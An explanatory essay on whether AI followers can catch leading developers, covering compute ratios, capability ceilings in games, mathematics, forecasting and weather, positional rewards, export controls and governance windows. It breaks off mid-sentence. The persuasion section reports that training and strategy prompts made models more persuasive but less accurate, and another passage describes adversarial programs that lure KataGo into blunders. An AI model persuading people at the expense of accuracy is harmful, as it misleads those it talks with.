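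Under logarithmic returns, that could happen only because the efficiency gains were unequal. V3 was not a reasoning model, while the leader at the time, o1, already was, so DeepSeek's gain that year included a large improvement that OpenAI had made earlier. Part of the gain also comes from using more compute on each answer, which the training figures leave out. A follower can gain this way only once from each method. After that, it needs another breakthrough to copy or one of its own.

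Epoch AI doubts that copying makes up for a tenfold compute gap. Leaders copy too, and open-weight developers publish more of their methods. Epoch AI also found that MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply copy finished recipes. Followers also have no obvious advantage in talent. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

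### Growing budgets

A follower has to increase its compute as fast as the leader just to keep their compute ratio constant. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent findings, compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

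Zhipu AI's revenue has doubled every year since 2022 and reached $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI. If its compute only doubled each year while Anthropic's quadrupled, the ratio of Anthropic's compute to Zhipu's would double annually and the gap would widen by almost 3 ECI points a year. Investors can fund faster growth for a while. By July 2026 they valued Zhipu at about $65 billion, nearly ten times its value when it went public in January.

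Besides limited money, Chinese companies face American export controls that restrict which chips they can buy, although they can rent some capacity abroad and smugglers supply more. Epoch AI found that the gap in training compute between the United States and China had grown, but not dramatically, and it thinks a much smaller gap is unlikely in the next two or three years. It also expects leaders to use their extra compute to run more AI systems that do research, which could widen the capability gap even if the ratio of leaders' compute to followers' stayed the same.

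The lag has been roughly steady so far, probably because several effects offset each other. Leaders have more compute and some methods that followers lack, while followers copy, distil and raise more money. None of the measurements can separate these effects, because developers rarely publish how much compute they use or whose outputs they train on.

### Models the public never sees

All the lags above start from the date when outsiders could test a leader's model, but the leader has usually had it for longer. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, as they suppose, it released Fable 5 about 114 days after that. Followers delay their releases too, but if a follower published its model as soon as training ended, a public lag of four months behind a leader that had waited 114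 days would mean an actual lag of nearly eight months.

A developer's restricted model can be much more capable than its public one. CAISI also tested Mythos Preview, which Anthropic didn't offer to the general public. It scored 80.1% on PortBench and 57.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 60.7% and 38.1% for Opus 4.8, which anyone could buy. On each test, GLM-5.2 trailed Mythos Preview by about twice as much as it trailed Opus 4.8.

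Withholding a model also prevents followers from training on its answers. A leader that kept its best models private would look closer to its rivals on every public index, even though the real gap might be growing.

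## Which capabilities have ceilings, and which may have none?

Whether a follower can catch up with a leader on a task depends on what limits performance. Some tasks have a best possible answer. In others, chance limits how accurate even the best judgement can be, or people stop responding to a model's attempts to influence them. For a few tasks, nobody has found a limit. It is hard to tell from past scores which of these applies, because in some board games scores rise at a steady rate until they reach the ceiling.

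| What limits performance | Example | Are leading systems near the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| A best possible answer | Handwritten digits, Connect Four | Yes |
| A mathematical proof | The exponent of matrix multiplication | They have reached it |
| Chance and missing information | Forecasting, weather | Unclear for forecasting, perhaps five days short for weather |
| The audience | Political persuasion | Probably for single messages, not for conversations |
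| The speed of the outside world | Drug development | Depends on how much of the work is waiting |
| Nothing known | Long software projects, mathematics, contests | No sign of it yet |

### Digits and small board games

Pilz and colleagues give reading handwritten digits as an example of a practical ceiling. Scores on MNIST, the standard collection of digit images, also have a ceiling, because some of its labels are wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) found 15 wrong labels among the 10,000 test images, so a model that read every digit correctly would score 99.85%.

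Small board games are more informative, because a computer can work out perfect play and researchers can watch other programs approach it. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 programs to play Hex on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, using AlphaZero, a DeepMind method in which a program learns by playing against itself. On each board, the best programs gained about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute until they matched a program that plays perfectly.

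While more compute still improves both developers' play, a leader with ten times the compute wins about 95% of games. The leader loses that advantage once the follower also has enough compute for perfect play. The follower reaches that point 20 months after the leader if efficiency grows 3.9-fold a year, as in the earlier examples.

Larger boards change the result. Jones found that each step up in size, such as from 8 × 8 to 9 × 9, multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven. If a board of size n takes c × 7ⁿ operations to master, the largest board that a developer can master with compute C is

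n = ln(C / c) / ln 7

These returns are logarithmic, so a developer with ten times the compute can master boards about 1.2 sizes larger (ln 10 / ln 7), however much compute both developers have. The follower catches up on one board after another but always trails in the size of board it can master. Jones's data end at 9 × 9, so the relation might not hold on much larger boards.

Jones also noticed that a program with twice its opponent's compute wins roughly two games in three. The odds would be the same if each player drew as many random numbers as it had units of compute, and the highest number won. If playing well were like this, extra compute would help for as long as there were better strategies left to find. But the match may be a coincidence, as Jones suspected. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) found a smaller advantage from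 extra compute in Connect Four and Pentago, where twice the compute wins only about 59% of games and ten times the compute wins 78%.

Neumann and Gros confirmed that their programs had reached a real ceiling by playing them against a solver, which calculates the best move. The largest Connect Four programs came within 10 Elo points of the solver, which is the difference between winning 50% and 51.4% of games. Ratings followed a straight line against the logarithm of compute up to that level, so a steady trend is weak evidence that a ceiling is far away. The Epoch Capabilities Index also followed a straight line up to September 2026, which suggests that leaders had not yet reached a general ceiling, but one could still be just ahead.

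The experiments also showed that the networks' errors on solver-labelled positions were a poor guide to how their playing strength would grow, which is a reason not to rely on prediction loss.

### Chess near perfect play

Nobody has solved chess, but most experts think that perfect play leads to a draw. The strongest engines now play close enough to perfectly that they seldom beat one another from an even position. In *Unbalanced Human Openings 2024*, Pohl played Stockfish 16 against Torch 1 from two sets of balanced openings. About 91% of the games were draws, and Stockfish was ahead by only 15 to 24 Elo points. In top-level correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may consult engines, draws rose from 82% of games in 2010–2013 to 97% in 2019.

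Results from the Top Chess Engine Championship seem to contradict this. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists 81 draws in the 100-game final of 2018–19 and only 36 in the final of early 2026. Draws fell because the organisers now prescribe openings that favour one side, not because the engines got worse. Each engine plays every opening from both sides. According to *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025), the engines had almost no freedom to choose a different variation.

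Unbalanced openings make differences between engines visible again. When Pohl gave White a clear advantage at the start, the same two engines drew only 33% to 57% of their games, and Stockfish's lead grew to between 67 and 92 points.

This also has a limit. If White starts with such a large advantage that a strong engine never loses from that side, the better engine can at most win with White and draw with Black. It then scores 1.5 points out of 2, or 75%, which corresponds to a lead of about 191 Elo points. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has worked on several engines, made this calculation in a 2022 forum thread, *Testing depend largely on good Openings*. He saw no obvious limit to how high ratings could climb if each new engine beat the previous one by less than that. But he thought the normal starting position left too little room for further gains.

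Chess engines are still improving. The Stockfish project reports that version 19 gained up to 44 Elo points over version 18 and won more than three times as many pairs of games as it lost. But an older engine is nearly as good at avoiding losses from the normal starting position.

### A limit that mathematicians can prove

In most fields, nobody can be sure that a better method doesn't exist. Matrix multiplication has been an exception since November 2026. A matrix is a table of numbers, and the school method for multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns each takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. By 1990 it was down to about 2.376, and over the next 34 years it fell only to about 2.371. Many researchers still believed that the best possible exponent was 2. It can't be lower, because the answer contains n² numbers.

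*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, on 2 October, and a proof that no method can have a lower one on 24 November. If a faster method existed, someone could use it repeatedly to shrink a certain kind of network, which checks whether all the words in a list are different. But a separate result shows that such networks can't become that small, so the faster method can't exist.

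After 34 years of slow progress, the exponent fell by 0.12 within weeks, so the slow progress was not evidence of a ceiling. Between OpenAI's two papers, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam showed that the type of argument behind the October method could never give an exponent below 9/4. Unlike the November proof, which covers every technique, their result limited only one, and a different technique might still have done better. The limit of a single reinforcement learning recipe is similar.

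Followers caught up quickly. Several researchers outside OpenAI soon found their own proofs of the October result. Less than four weeks after OpenAI's paper, *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explained the method and gave an algorithm that anyone can use. No amount of compute will improve the exponent, so OpenAI has no remaining advantage on this question.

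The limit applies only to the exponent, which describes how the work grows for very large matrices, not how much work any particular size takes. Doubling the size multiplies the work by 8 with the school method, by about 5.2 at the 2024 record and by about 4.8 at the new exponent. For matrices with 1,000 rows, the proof shows only that a method needs at least 2.8 million multiplications or divisions, compared with a billion multiplications for the school method. Maier expects no effect on practical computing, where developers can still compete on chips, memory use and the efficiency of their programs.

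### Forecasting

Forecasters face a limit that comes from chance. A common way to grade a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, where 1 means the event occurred and 0 means it didn't. Lower is better. If an event has a true probability p, given everything a forecaster could know, and the forecast is q, the expected score is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

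Better judgement can remove the first term but not the second. If p is 70%, a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.21. A forecaster who says 75% expects 0.2125, and one who says 80% expects 0.22. The forecaster who says 80% is off by twice as much as the one who says 75%, but their expected scores differ by only 0.0075. It would take about 150 such questions for the expected difference to reach twice its standard error.

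The limit also depends on what information the forecaster has. Someone who has seen an unpublished poll has a different p from everyone else, and may forecast more accurately than anyone could by reasoning from public sources alone.

AI systems have recently reached the level of very good human forecasters. The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI systems. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it had been 20 points. In September, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026).

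Parity with the best people doesn't prove that there is a ceiling at their level. Chess engines kept improving for decades after an IBM computer beat the world champion in 1997, and AI forecasters may likewise improve beyond the human level. However, the gap between AI and the best human forecasters closed quickly and then stayed near zero for another season. A ceiling would produce that pattern, but one more season is too little evidence to tell whether there is one.

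Comparing AI systems with each other would be a better test. If the newest models stopped outscoring much weaker ones over several hundred questions, that would suggest little avoidable error remained. If they kept pulling ahead, the tie with the professionals would only be the point at which AI caught up with them, not a ceiling.

### How far ahead can anyone predict the weather?

Weather forecasts go wrong because small errors in the starting measurements grow. Suppose that every error grows at the same rate λ, and that a forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size E. Starting from an error of e₀, the forecast lasts for

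t = ln(E / e₀) / λ

Halving the starting error then always adds the same amount of time. These would be logarithmic returns to better measurement, with no ceiling.

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the atmosphere is even harder to predict, because errors in small features, such as clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones, such as storms. In a standard model of turbulence, each time instruments halve the size of the smallest feature they can measure, the forecast range grows by only 63% as much as it did the previous time. If the first halving adds one day, all the halvings together can't add more than 2.7 days, even if the measurements become almost perfect.

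The usual estimate is that day-to-day weather can be predicted at most about two weeks ahead. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, used detailed simulations to estimate the benefit of better measurements. Useful forecasts now reach about ten days ahead, and reducing the starting errors to a tenth of their present size would extend them by up to five days. Forecasts of small-scale events such as thunderstorms would improve much less.

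Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenged this limit in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*. They adjusted the starting conditions of 2020 forecasts by GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, to match the actual weather that followed as closely as possible. This reduced errors at ten days by 86% on average, and the forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days.

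A real forecaster couldn't do this, because finding the right adjustment requires knowing the later weather. Some of the adjustment also seems to have compensated for GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting conditions to another AI model, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, its errors fell by at most 21%. AI models may also be unsuited to finding the limit. *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) found that Pangu-Weather fails to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, so a researcher who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the weather is predictable indefinitely. The two-week estimate is less secure than it used to be, but nobody has shown that a longer forecast is possible in practice.

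A large compute budget gives little advantage in weather forecasting. GraphCast produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip, and anyone can download the model. Better observations would probably improve forecasts more than a bigger model would, and national weather services share many of theirs.

### Persuasion

The audience can also set a limit. *Scaling Language Model Size Yields Diminishing Returns for Single-Message Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 720 messages written by 24 language models, covering ten American political issues, on almost 26,000 people. Larger models were more persuasive, but with sharply diminishing returns. The best models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller.

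Most of the difference arose because small models sometimes wrote incoherent messages or strayed from the topic. When the researchers controlled for this, the effect of model size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. The leading models already wrote coherent messages on the right topic every time, so they had no room to improve in that respect.

Later work suggests that this apparent ceiling on persuasion mostly applied to single messages. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk with 19 models about 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions about 41% more than a 200-word message from the same model. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%.

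In conversations, models trained with ten times the compute shifted opinions by about 1.6 more points on a 100-point scale. But training a model specifically to persuade raised its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and telling it which strategy to use raised it by up to 27%. The most effective strategy was to supply a lot of facts and evidence. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

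A follower can use these methods too. Persuasion training made an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama about as persuasive as GPT-4o. For persuasion, the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's matters less than knowing which training works and being willing to use it.

It is unclear how much more persuasive conversation with a model can become. Opinion is measured on a 100-point scale, so people who already agree can't move far. The participants were also paid to take part. Most voters wouldn't spend ten minutes discussing policy with a chatbot, so outside the laboratory they may stop paying attention long before the model runs out of arguments.

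### Long projects and mathematics

No comparable limit has appeared in software. The length of task that models can complete is still growing, and METR has too few long tasks to tell whether a minimum error rate will eventually stop this growth. A customer may reach a limit sooner if they can't describe in advance what a longer project should produce.

Mathematics combines closed tasks with an endless supply of new ones. The collection that contains the matrix result also includes OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little space is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians did not settle the three-dimensional case until 2025. Once such a proof is public, every follower can read it, and the leader can't make the result any more true. But the leader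 can move on to a harder problem, much as a Hex program can move on to a larger board.

Mathematics as a whole has a known limit, because Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can decide every mathematical statement. We can't tell from this limit how close current models are to the hardest problems that anyone *can* solve. In the 2026 results, models went beyond the best human work on several famous problems. But a list of successes leaves out how many problems the models tried and failed to solve, so it is hard to estimate how quickly difficulty rises.

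Checking a model's work is a nearer obstacle. Maier reports that OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry papers in October after someone found a sign error. None had a computer-checked proof. A model can attempt very long arguments without accumulating mistakes if a computer can verify every step, but many fields have no such check.

### Opponents who adapt

A contest against an opponent who keeps learning has no fixed standard to reach. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that some abilities relevant to misuse, such as adapting to active defenders or attacking many targets, may be unbounded or depend on relative position. They add that attackers and defenders need not be on the same scale. Attackers benefit from a model slightly better at finding software faults, and defenders from one better at repairing them.

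Game theory provides a kind of ceiling. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that in any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss and the number of strategies is finite, each side has a strategy that guarantees a certain average result whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, that strategy is to choose at random. Two players who both use it break even on average, regardless of their compute. But trading and cyber conflict usually involve more than two parties, so the theorem usually doesn't cover them.

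More compute doesn't guarantee success against an opponent who looks for weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained programs to defeat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The programs took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo and won more than 97% of their games against it. They were poor at Go in general but could lure KataGo into serious blunders. A human expert learned the trick and used it to beat other leading Go programs. Versions of KataGo trained against the attack still had the weakness.

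The result also exposes a weakness in Elo ratings. Jones notes that they assume strength is transitive, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should usually beat C. The KataGo attackers broke this pattern, since amateurs could beat programs that beat KataGo. In such contests, a leader may have no ceiling and still lose to a follower who has studied it closely.

### Is human ability close to the limit?

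These cases bear on an older dispute about intelligence in general. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that the world limits performance more than a lack of intelligence does. They think there are few real-world tasks where human limitations let AI far surpass people, as it has in chess. Their reasons are that people already work in teams and with tools, and that some errors are unavoidable.

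"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The Metaculus tie is consistent with the first prediction so far, but a clear win for AI over several more seasons would count against it. The persuasion experiments hardly test the second, because they measured opinions on political issues, and it is much easier to change someone's view of a policy than to get them to act against their own interests.

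Mathematics is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Experts had worked on the matrix exponent for more than fifty years, with tools and in teams, and AI went well beyond them within two months. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that mathematicians need no experiments and can check a proof without waiting for real-world results. That seems right, but then their argument covers only tasks that depend on slow or unpredictable events in the world, and doesn't establish that human ability is generally near the ceiling.

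Chollet, who devised ARC-AGI, took a related position in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence is always adapted to particular problems and depends on its surroundings, so a brilliant mind achieves little without a civilisation's books, tools and colleagues. He also pointed to science, where the number of researchers has grown exponentially but progress has been roughly linear, because researchers use up the easier discoveries in each field and larger groups are harder to coordinate.

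If Chollet is right about science, though, returns are logarithmic, which means they have no ceiling and a leader keeps its advantage. His argument gives us reason to doubt that AI will improve itself explosively, but not to expect followers to catch up.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that nothing makes human intelligence a natural stopping point. His main evidence comes from evolution. Human brains are three to four times as large as those of chimpanzees and use a lot of energy. If extra brainpower had quickly stopped being useful, natural selection would have stopped favoring larger brains. Instead, brains kept growing, and as a result humans can do far more than chimpanzees.

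Chess and the matrix exponent support the claim that the human level isn't special. Chess engines' progress didn't slow when they passed it, and the exponent's proven limit of 9/4 doesn't depend on human intelligence. The evolutionary argument is weaker as evidence about compute, because it rests on a single lineage and on changes in how brains work as well as in their size. It also can't show that every task rewards more intelligence. A mind far more intelligent than ours would still be marked wrong for correctly reading a mislabelled digit, and could forecast the weather only as far ahead as its measurements allow.

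Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, looks for a position between these in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He asks about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a little more intelligence helps when other things are in short supply. An air force with too few planes, for example, gains nothing from more pilots. He argues that intelligence may be limited by a lack of data, the time experiments take, human institutions, chaotic systems and the laws of physics. He expects it to overcome many of these limits over time, but not physical laws.

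This view fits the cases above better than either of the stronger positions, but partly because it allows for almost any outcome. His forecast for biology is easier to test. He thinks AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, about a tenfold speed-up. That is possible only if AI can speed up the work that takes up at least 90% of research time now.

Suppose a new drug takes ten years, of which four are research that AI can speed up and six are trials that it can't. Even infinitely fast research would leave six years of trials, so AI could make the whole process only about 1.7 times as fast. This also limits the value of a lead. If a follower's AI makes the research ten times as fast and the leader's makes it a hundred times as fast, the follower needs 6.4 years and the leader 6.04, a difference of about four months.

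Google DeepMind reports no significant acceleration in its AI research, as one would expect if steps that AI can't speed up delay the whole process. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic suggests that such bottlenecks can be overcome, at least in a field where most experiments run on computers.

Amodei answers that AI could shorten medical trials too. Many are slow because the drugs work only slightly better than existing treatments, so researchers need many patients to detect the difference. The COVID-19 vaccines, which were highly effective, won approval in under a year. If the leader's model could find drugs that effective but the follower's could not, and trials of those drugs took one year instead of six, the lead in the example would grow from four months to more than five years.

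## If capabilities converge, does the leader's advantage end?

The leader and the follower end up with nearly the same score on a bounded measure, but they may still earn very different amounts. Some rewards depend on rank, a developer with more chips can run more copies of an equally good model, and a leader may keep the customers it won while its model was better.

### Rewards that depend on rank

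A positional reward depends on being better than rivals, however small the difference. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a government contract that goes to the best-performing model. Pilz and colleagues mention trading, lawsuits, and entertainment, where companies compete for a fixed amount of attention. Even near a ceiling, the leader stays slightly ahead because it always has more effective compute. It could win the same contract every year even as the score gap shrinks towards zero.

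Chance weakens this advantage. In the logistic example, the two developers' scores were first 23 points apart, then 7, then 1. Suppose a contract worth $100 million goes to the model with the higher measured score. If the buyer could measure scores exactly, the leader would get the full $100 million each time. But if each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between the two has a standard deviation of about 7.1. The leader then wins with probability Φ(gap / 7.1), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

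| Gap between true scores | Leader's chance of winning | Leader's expected reward minus follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 23 points | 99.9% | $100 million |
| 7 points | 85% | $69 million |
| 1 point | 56% | $13 million |

The reward gap shrinks only because the random error stays the same size while the score gap closes. If the buyer averaged 100 independent trials, the error would fall to a tenth of its size, and a leader one point ahead would win about 94% of the time. In games where Elo ratings rise with the logarithm of compute, a fixed compute ratio keeps the head-to-head win rate constant, so luck doesn't reduce the leader's expected reward.

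Financial markets show that being first can stay profitable even when the leader's margin shrinks. High-frequency traders profit from brief mismatches between the prices of related assets, and the first to react takes the profit. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, argue that this competition wastes effort on speed. According to the Richmond Fed, they found that the profitability of these opportunities stayed constant even though the median mismatch fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011.

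In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) find that the average race is worth only about half of the smallest step by which a price can change, but they estimate that all the races together are worth about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. Six firms account for over 80% of the wins and over 80% of the losses. Firms nearly as fast as the leaders therefore sometimes beat them, although slower firms rarely take part.

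### What a better negotiator is worth

Bargaining is partly positional, since a better price for the seller is a worse one for the buyer. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees without human intervention. In two of the four versions of the market, each employee had an even chance of being represented by Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Opus 4.5, its best at the time. The average price was about $20, and for the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Sales from Opus to Haiku averaged $24.18, compared with $18.63 when Opus was on both sides.

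The participants didn't seem to notice the difference. On a scale where 4 was perfectly fair, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. A customer who can't tell that a weaker agent is costing them money may have little reason to pay for a better one, which would limit what the leader can earn from its advantage.

Opus and Haiku differed widely in capability, so the experiment doesn't show that a very small gap would affect prices. Other studies disagree about how much capability helps. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found large differences between models when one side's gain was the other's loss, and negotiating ability grew with model size. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which simulated bargaining in supply chains, more capable models mainly increased the total value of the deal. How the two sides divided that value depended more on the model's developer and each side's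 patience. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) reports that an agent trained without rivals reached far fewer deals once it had to compete for scarce partners. So a sophisticated negotiator can do badly if its training didn't resemble the market.

### Ten times as many copies

If two models are equally good, the developer with ten times the inference compute can run ten times as many copies. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares these copies to employees and argues that the United States, with roughly ten times China's compute, could employ proportionally more of them in fields from drug discovery to logistics. The commentary's chart gives compute shares of 77% and 12%, a ratio closer to six. It also predicted that Chinese models would match American ones in 2025, which was too early, but the argument about copies doesn't depend on the date.

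For work that divides easily, such as answering customers' emails, ten times the copies can do ten times the work. Research is harder to divide. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models research as a set of tasks, of which AI can do a share α. X is the amount of AI labour, measured in human researchers, and L is the number of actual human researchers. As long as α is no greater than X / (L + X), research output is

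R = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The constant σ describes how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. Tadepalli uses 0.61, which means that tasks only humans can do hold up the rest. Suppose the leader and the follower have equal human staff, the follower's AI labour is worth ten times that staff, and the leader's is worth a hundred times. The formula gives these outputs, where 1 is what the staff would produce without AI:

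| Share of tasks AI can do | Follower's output | Leader's output | Leader ÷ follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 6.2 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 9.2 |

Ten times as much AI labour produces only about 30% more research when AI can do half the tasks, but more than nine times as much research when it can do almost all of them. So the number of copies a developer runs may matter most when the models are very capable, even if every developer's models are equally good. Tadepalli also allows for duplication, since researchers working in parallel may make the same discovery. If the pace of progress rises with the square root of research output, a developer with nine times the output progresses three times as fast.

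### Customers, data and scale

A leader can also use a temporary lead to gain advantages that don't depend on its model. Pilz and colleagues give the example of Google building its chatbot into its search engine and office software. Customers who have organised their work around a product may stay even when a rival's model is just as good. Early profits can pay for larger facilities, and a leader may try to exclude smaller competitors. If it collects high-quality data that others can't get, that data may improve its next model.

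Having more customers lowers the training cost per customer. If two developers each spend $1 billion on training equally good models, one with 100 million customers has to recover $10 from each, while one with 10 million has to recover $100. The larger developer can charge less and still have more to spend on the next model.

Recent usage figures suggest that lock-in is far from complete. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter in April 2026 were Chinese, which it attributes partly to their low cost. But OpenRouter lets programmers switch easily between models, so its users are probably among the least tied to any developer. The ranking is much weaker evidence about lock-in at companies whose staff use AI through their office software.

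### The governance window

The gap on a bounded measure grows before it shrinks, so a leader may have its greatest advantage while few others have a new capability. Pilz and colleagues note that a developer whose model first passes an important threshold may briefly have a monopoly. Even if followers later reach the same level, they can't undo what the leader did in the meantime.

Gundlach and colleagues call the period when large developers are far ahead of widely available models a "governance window". Regulators then have only a few companies to oversee, and trusted organisations can learn how powerful models behave and develop safety procedures before everyone has similar models. But it is also dangerous, because it gives small groups time to accumulate power and influence.

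According to Gundlach and colleagues, a safe organisation could gain more time for safety research by investing faster. On their assumptions, the leader takes three years to reach a level of effective compute that a follower on a constant budget reaches after 5.8 years, so the leader has 2.8 years before the follower reaches the same level. If the leader multiplied its spending by 10 each year instead of by 3.6, it would reach that level in 2.2 years and have 3.6 years before the follower did.

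The follower reaches the capability on the same date in both cases. The window is ten months longer entirely because the leader gets there sooner, so the extra time improves safety only if the leader is careful and uses it well. A large rival laboratory would reach the capability much earlier than this follower, so the long window is mainly time to prepare for small developers, not for the leader's closest competitors.

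A short lead would matter more if the leader could use its models to speed up their own improvement before others caught up. Tadepalli distinguishes two kinds of progress that this would require. Efficiency gains reduce the compute needed for research tasks that AI can already do, so the same chips supply more AI labour. Capability gains let AI take on new research tasks. Humans eventually become the bottleneck without new capabilities, and a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks if efficiency doesn't improve.

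Tadepalli ran simulations under a wide range of assumptions. In 49% of them, both kinds of progress were fast enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, and in 80%, efficiency was the slower of the two. The 49% isn't a forecast, and the model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which could be a serious bottleneck.

The paper doesn't model competing developers, but its results bear on how quickly a leader could pull away. In the central estimate, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of 2 needed for sustained acceleration. In the long run, after allowing for duplicated effort, each doubling of research would speed up progress by only about 5%, which is too slow for a lead of a few months to become decisive. Near the top of the estimated range, each doubling would more than double the pace of progress, and followers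 a few months behind might never catch up.

### What export controls can achieve

American export controls restrict China's access to advanced chips, which raises the compute ratio. Fogelson and colleagues argue that the effect of these controls depends on the capability. On an unbounded measure such as task length, the controls can maintain a gap as long as they restrict compute. On a bounded measure, they only delay the follower, provided its effective compute keeps growing exponentially, even if more slowly than the leader's.

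If controls halve a follower's compute and its effective compute grows 14-fold a year, the follower reaches each capability level about three months later (the time-lag formula gives ln 2 / ln 14 = 0.26 years). Under logarithmic returns, the follower also scores a fixed number of points lower for as long as the restriction lasts. On a test that both developers have nearly mastered, its score barely drops. Controls that slow the growth of the follower's compute have a larger effect because the delay keeps getting longer.

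RAND argues that chip controls limit a country's AI industry more than they limit its best model. A country with few chips can still concentrate enough of them on one training run to produce a competitive model, but it then has fewer left for experiments, serving customers and supporting several leading developers. Controls could therefore let the leader keep running more copies of its models even after the follower's models are equally capable.

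This works only if the controls are effective. RAND lists several failures, the largest involving the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Huawei used a Chinese proxy company to obtain about 3 million chip components from TSMC, enough to match the computing power of roughly a million Nvidia H100 chips. Smuggling cases typically involved tens of thousands of chips.

Asia Society doubts that restricting compute can maintain a gap between models. It says that Chinese models went from 12–14 months behind American ones to two or three months behind while the United States was tightening its controls. Most measured lags are longer than two or three months, and the gap might have closed further without controls. Still, this record would make it hard to defend a policy as a way to secure a lasting lead in model quality.

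The American government has also tried to control the models themselves. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a framework published in January 2025 that covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. The new administration rescinded it in May, before its main obligations took effect. A later letter required a licence for any export of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to a foreign person. Such rules could slow distillation, which chip controls don't prevent, but they keep the models from foreign customers who would use them for defence.

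### When a delay is worth having

A delay of a few months before followers catch up can be valuable if people use it. If a new model is unusually good at finding faults in software, its developer can help repair important programs before attackers have a similar model. Pilz and colleagues want governments to use this period to find out from leading developers what their models can do and to prepare defences.

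Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get a comparable one. A state agency may be able to steal the model's weights or train a copy on its answers, but the volunteers who maintain a free program usually can't. Under Commey's baseline assumptions, skilled attackers find a substitute after 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders after 1.43 years. Withholding the model then gives the attackers a head start, though it may still be the better choice if it stops many less skilled criminals.

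A developer can instead give selected defenders the model before releasing it to everyone. This gives them a real head start only if they finish deploying their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Let μ be the rate at which defenders finish, λ the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ the length of the window in years. Under Commey's assumptions, the chance of success is

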